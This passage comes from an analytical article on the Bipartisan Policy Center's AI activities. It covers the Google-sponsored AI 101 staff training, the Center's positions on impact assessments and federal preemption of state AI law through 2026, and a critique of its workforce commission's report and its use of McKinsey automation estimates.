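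Romanoff told The Hill that Google had no role in crafting the curriculum and that the Center kept its "fierce independence" from funders in editorial matters. But Monahan said Google contributed its "ability to create resources and a platform for delivering the program", while the Center contributed policy expertise and Carnegie Mellon contributed research and teaching. The two accounts are consistent if Google's resources were technical, but not if they included teaching material.

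Romanoff's answer also leaves unclear who chose the subjects and speakers. A sponsor has little at stake in a lesson on the difference between AI and machine learning, but one on competition, privacy or copyright could matter a great deal to Google, which spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. The Technology Project worked on competition and privacy, so the Center had people who could have taught both, but it is unclear whether it held a workshop on either. The health slides list liability among the questions for legislators, so difficult subjects were not entirely excluded.

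A sponsor can also benefit from a course's overall tone. In its literacy explainer, the Center treats mistrust as a barrier to AI adoption and presents education as a way to reduce fear. Walker made a similar point at the launch when he called for making AI tools easier to learn about and use. Education could just as well leave people more worried if their worries are justified. Google's sponsorship of AI 101 probably did not create the Center's outlook, because the Center's *Advancing AI* had discussed raising public awareness and building trust three years before the programme began. A list of sessions and speakers showing who proposed each would answer most of the remaining questions.

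### Reach and results

The Center wrote in a late 2025 article that it had "briefed and engaged hundreds of Hill staffers" through AI 101. The article survives in a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*. Members' offices and committees employ well over 10,000 people, so this is probably a few per cent of congressional staff. "Engaged" could include people who only attended an event or a short briefing.

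The Center's public accounts of AI 101 do not include attendance figures for each workshop, a survey of participants or a test of what they learned. The annual report for 2024 does not list AI 101 among the year's achievements, although it includes 47 events, more than 1,700 meetings with congressional offices and a separate effort to inform staff about AI in health care. A short quiz before and after each recorded workshop would have taken little effort and would at least have shown whether participants could distinguish machine learning from big data.

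Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) takes nearly the opposite approach, bringing a small group of staff to California for three days each August. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* reports 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, when the parties were evenly represented. Stanford HAI put the 2023 figure at 28. Outsiders can check attendance because congressional staff must disclose trips that others pay for, whereas watching a recorded workshop leaves no public record. Stanford stated in a 2024 travel filing with the U.S. House of Representatives that every House invitee's job included AI oversight, while AI 101 was for staff who did not specialize in AI.

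The boot camp covers far more. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions, on subjects from chips and data to law, national security and AI agents. The boot camp is also open to some industry influence, as its speakers included Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But participants could question them in person and hear from academics the same day.

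The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published *The Policymaker’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 as a single page for new members of Congress and their staff. It defines 14 terms, including agents and model weights, summarises recent proposals and lists seven risks. One is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues goals that people did not intend. The text of the Center's 2023 slides and its health slides does not mention that risk. Each organisation chose which subjects to cover, so staff who used only the guide would get a different idea of what Congress should worry about from staff who used only the slides. Such material can also go out of date quickly. The guide describes President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked a week after the guide came out.

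It is unclear whether AI 101 was still running in 2026. The last clear sign of it is the Center's article of late 2025, which describes the programme's past work but announces no new workshops. Romanoff had left the post of technology director. The Center's side of the work had not stopped altogether, since the lobbying organisation BPC Action published a one-page brief on learning and working with AI in July 2026, though a brief does not replace a course.

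## Positions on federal AI law and workforce policy, 2021 to 2026

The experts who advised the Center on its 2020 strategy argued most about impact assessments, structured reviews of the harms an AI system may cause, made before or during its use. They could not agree on what form an assessment should take or how precisely it should deal with bias. In 2022 the Center held four more meetings on the subject with people from industry, government, universities and civil society.

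### What the experts agreed on

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* lists six goals the experts shared. They wanted to try voluntary frameworks before binding rules, and to treat an assessment as a continuing process, not a single document. They thought assessments should measure more than accuracy, suit the sector, involve people from outside computer science and begin with the training data.

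The Center's example for the third goal is a health company that wants to identify patients likely to end up in the emergency room and give them extra care. The company uses past health spending as a stand-in for need. People of colour may spend less than other patients who are just as ill, so the system can underestimate their risk. It could still predict spending very accurately, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the problem.

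These goals were fairly easy to agree on because they impose no obligations. The article ends with ten harder, open questions, including which uses count as high-risk and who should decide, both of which a law on impact assessments would have to answer. Industry panellists wanted to work through outside auditing and certification before any binding rules, while academics pressed harder for civil rights protections. More surprisingly, civil society panellists thought that the transparency created by assessments should strengthen a company's internal checks rather than expose it to more liability. That might make companies more candid, but people harmed by an AI system would have less to use against those companies.

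### Advice to NIST and the Commerce Department

In 2021 NIST was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center supported the voluntary approach and asked for more care in health care, lending, criminal justice and housing than in low-risk areas. It also wanted NIST to consider the different consequences of false alarms and missed cases, for example when a system reads MRI scans for cancer.

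The Center also warned that measures of fairness can be mutually exclusive. Suppose that 10 of every 100 loan applicants in one group would default, and 30 of every 100 in another. A lender's system flags 80% of future defaulters in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants. The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But 47% of the flagged applicants in the first group would default, against 77% in the second, so a flag is less reliable for the first group. Unless the system predicts perfectly, making flags equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. The Center asked NIST for guidance on which measure to use in which setting.

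In one sentence of its 2021 comments, the Center suggested that NIST could become the main source of risk standards and that state agencies should adopt them. This suggestion anticipated the later dispute over state law.

By June 2023, the Center wanted more than voluntary standards. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked how to hold AI developers and users accountable. The Center's reply, *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, noted that experts had generally preferred a voluntary framework in 2022, but that the spread of generative AI had since led experts in several sectors to call for legislation sooner. It recommended that Congress set broad legal requirements to protect civil rights and leave the details to federal agencies. Voluntary standards would still have a role, and the balance between them and legal requirements would depend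 on how AI was used. The Center had already told NIST that companies needed "more substantial incentives" to adopt NIST's framework.

It also repeated its call for a federal privacy law, but cautioned that strict limits on data could make it harder to test systems for bias. For example, a company that isn't allowed to record applicants' race will struggle to tell whether its software treats them differently by race.

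The 2023 comments describe a growing number of differing state and local rules. New York City required bias audits of some automated hiring tools, Illinois regulated AI analysis of video interviews, and Colorado restricted the use of algorithms in insurance. The Center argued that such differences confuse developers and make it harder for enforcement agencies to work together. It wanted more consistent laws but did not ask Congress to override the states. It also did not settle which uses were high-risk, calling this "an open question".

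The Bipartisan Policy Center's next positions were mostly endorsements. *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* welcomed the 2024 plan by Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, especially its support for NIST funding, a privacy law and worker training. In December 2024, BPC Action urged the House to continue its bipartisan AI task force.

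### Preemption and the 99–1 vote

In 2025 Congress debated whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. State legislatures considered thousands of AI bills that year and enacted hundreds. The Center's late 2025 article on eight considerations for AI governance, partly preserved on Longterm Wiki, began by arguing that "preemption debates will hinge on federal standards". It cited the Senate's 99–1 vote that summer against a moratorium on state AI regulation. It wrote that many senators had objected to overriding state law without replacing it, as well as to the length of the ban. An automated summary on Longterm Wiki lists privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement as subjects for the federal standards.

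The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, from a moratorium, which only pauses the states' authority and need not put anything in its place.

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have bound cities and counties as well as states (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, it would have stopped them from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. Supporters then renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, exempted laws that apply generally, and attached conditions. The Senate removed it on July 1 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

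The vote partly supports the Center's reading. If length had been the main problem, halving it should have won over more senators. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the five-year version and then abandoned it, gave almost the same reason as the Center. She said that until Congress passed laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025).

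But not all 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium because they agreed with that argument. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Other senators wanted to protect state powers as such, and a federal standard might not satisfy them. The vote shows that this moratorium could not pass, but a better test of the argument would be a vote on preemption combined with substantial federal rules, which the Senate did not hold.

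Supporters of a moratorium argue that AI products cross state lines and that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, attributes American leadership in digital technology to Congress's decisions in the 1990s, which spared the internet from state-by-state licensing. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, makes a narrower case for limited, temporary preemption while Congress prepares a lasting framework.

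Opponents reply that the framework may never come. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, called the proposal "a prohibition, not preemption", because no federal law would fill the gap. It accepted that divergent state laws can be costly but noted that they did not stop companies from operating across state lines. Social media is a precedent for opponents' concern. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI and Workforce Readiness*, Senator Mark Warner recalled that years of bipartisan intent to regulate it had produced nothing.

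The disagreement depends largely on whether a moratorium would make Congress more or less likely to pass a federal law. An expiry date could force Congress to act. But companies that already had relief from state law would have less reason to accept federal rules, and Congress could extend the ban, as it did with the three-year ban on state taxes on internet access that it passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. The Center's insistence on a federal standard seems right, because the standard is what the public gets in exchange for losing state protections.

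### The federal proposals of 2026

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state AI laws would still take a compromise between the parties. Legislation generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, except under the special procedure for budget bills.

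The White House followed in March 2026 with its National Policy Framework for AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a tension between the framework's preemption of state laws and its preference for "non-regulatory methods" at the federal level. Such a plan should struggle in Congress, by the Center's reasoning from a few months earlier.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to TechYes' *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years* (2026), a repost of a news brief. It comes much closer to what the Center described, because it would create federal rules as well as preempt state laws.

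Some supporters of regulation still objected to the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it preempted state law too broadly. His objection exposes a gap in the Center's argument, since a federal standard can substitute for a state law only if it covers the same problem. Rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models would not help a job applicant who lost the protection of New York City's bias audits.

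Neither the Center nor BPC Action appears to have taken a public position on the March framework, the June draft, mandatory testing of frontier models, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of those models so that safety work can keep up. In August 2026 BPC Action listed only three items on AI: its 2020 support for the Hurd–Kelly resolution, its 2024 appeal on the House task force, and a July 2026 one-page brief on learning and work. The Center may have advised congressional offices privately, but it seems to have stopped contributing publicly to the preemption debate just as Congress got a detailed bipartisan text to discuss.

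The Bipartisan Policy Center's usual method of pairing Republicans with Democrats may also have helped little here. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two rival coalitions. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to curb large technology companies and slow AI development. In the other, more pragmatic members of both parties want to speed up AI adoption and strengthen American leadership. The Bipartisan Policy Center's earlier work is closer to the second coalition, though its support for civil rights requirements and a privacy law does not clearly belong to either.

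### The Commission on the American Workforce

The Center was more active on work and education. In February 2025 it set up the Commission on the American Workforce, led by former governors Bill Haslam, a Tennessee Republican, and Deval Patrick, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 24 commissioners included executives from Walmart, GE Aerospace and the investment firm KKR, along with state officials, university leaders and heads of foundations. None held a trade union post, although some of the 52 working-group experts may have. Funding came from Amazon and seven philanthropic organisations, including the Lumina Foundation, whose president was a commissioner.

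The Bipartisan Policy Center published the commission's report, *A Nation at Risk to a Nation at Work*, in March 2026. It has 15 recommendations, on subjects from school tests to child care and Social Security. The first is for Congress to create a Talent Advisory Council in the Executive Office of the President, with a director confirmed by the Senate. The council would be modelled on the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy across departments. By the Center's count, the government spends over $250 billion a year on more than 150 education, training and child care programmes. The new council would look for overlaps and gaps among them, write a national strategy and regularly publish figures on how well workers' skills match the jobs available.

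The commission's proposal called for more federal coordination while the Trump administration was trying to dismantle the Department of Education and return its work to the states (Blad, 2026). The commission tried to reconcile the two approaches by leaving most of the implementation to governors.

The commission also recommends a skill savings account. Workers, employers and the government could all pay in, with tax advantages, and workers could spend the money on anything from a short course to a degree. They would keep the account when they changed jobs. The idea resembles the Lifelong Learning Accounts in the Center's 2020 workforce paper, and the commission cites Maine, Washington and Indiana as examples. The commission doesn't specify contribution limits or the amount the government would contribute. Both matter because tax relief is worth most to people with higher incomes. Without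 a public contribution, the account could do little for low-paid workers whose jobs are at risk.

### Where the 57% comes from

The commission contrasts two figures from the consultancy McKinsey to show how urgent the problem is. In 2023 McKinsey estimated that automation could affect 30% of US work hours by 2030. By late 2025, the commission writes, "that estimate had nearly doubled", because existing technology could automate 57% of work hours. The Bipartisan Policy Center repeats the 57% figure in the executive summary without naming McKinsey.

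The 57% figure comes from McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November 2025, which estimates the share of work hours spent on activities that currently demonstrated technology could in theory perform. Software agents, which handle non-physical work, account for 44% of work hours and robots for 13% (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Lichtenberg (2025) stresses in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job* that the total does not mean 57% of jobs will disappear. An employer still has to buy the technology, fit it into the business and trust it, and may then give workers other tasks.

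The two McKinsey figures are therefore not evidence that an estimate nearly doubled. The 30% came from a scenario for how much automation businesses would adopt by 2030, whereas the 57% excludes adoption. In 2023, McKinsey already estimated technical potential at 60% to 70% of employees' time worldwide. That figure covers more countries and is not directly comparable either, but it does not support a sudden doubling. AI improved quickly between 2023 and 2025, and the commission could have shown this with direct evidence of what AI systems could do.

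### Do the recommendations fit AI?

None of the 15 headline recommendations mentions AI. Where the details mention it, it is mostly as a tool, for example to advise students or help update O*NET, the federal database of occupations and their required skills. Yet in July 2026 the Center and its lobbying partner, BPC Action, used a one-page BPC Action brief, *Learning and Working in the Age of AI*, to present the commission's work as a response to AI. In the brief, BPC Action argues that people have worried about the economic effects of new technology before and that "AI only requires us to work more quickly".

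Some of the proposals are relevant to AI. Up-to-date information on jobs and wages would help the government notice if AI was displacing workers, and faster updates to O*NET would help colleges keep their courses current. Others have little to do with AI, such as a scorecard comparing state school tests with a national one, which addresses a problem that existed long before ChatGPT. The selection is also odd. BPC Action's seven recommendations include wider AI literacy, which is not among the commission's 15, but omit skill savings accounts, which would help adults retrain in mid-career.

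The commission argues that AI replaces the formal knowledge and codified skills young workers bring to their first jobs more than the judgement that comes with experience. If so, more certificates and digital skill records may document the abilities that are losing value. Apprenticeships and other training at work, which the commission also supports, would be a better answer, but they depend on employers still wanting beginners. Much of the commission's case for urgency rests on AI's effect on entry-level jobs, but it had not settled what that effect is. The Bipartisan Policy Center lists the question among its topics for future research.

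The commission's 15 recommendations also offer little to people who lose their jobs and cannot quickly find others. In 2024 the Center encouraged senators to examine whether the social safety net was adequate for job losses caused by AI. The commission notes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by imports, began to shut down in 2022, but none of the recommendations would revive or replace it.

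The best defence of the commission's approach is that better schools, portable training money and affordable child care would be useful whether AI eliminates many jobs or few. Margaret Spellings, the Center's president, made a similar argument in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, calling for a system flexible enough for whatever comes next. Flexibility is sensible when forecasts differ so widely, but it leaves open what Congress should do first if unemployment rises sharply. A separate commission led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former House speaker Paul Ryan, and hosted by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, has taken on that question. The Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* promises policy plans for several possible AI futures.
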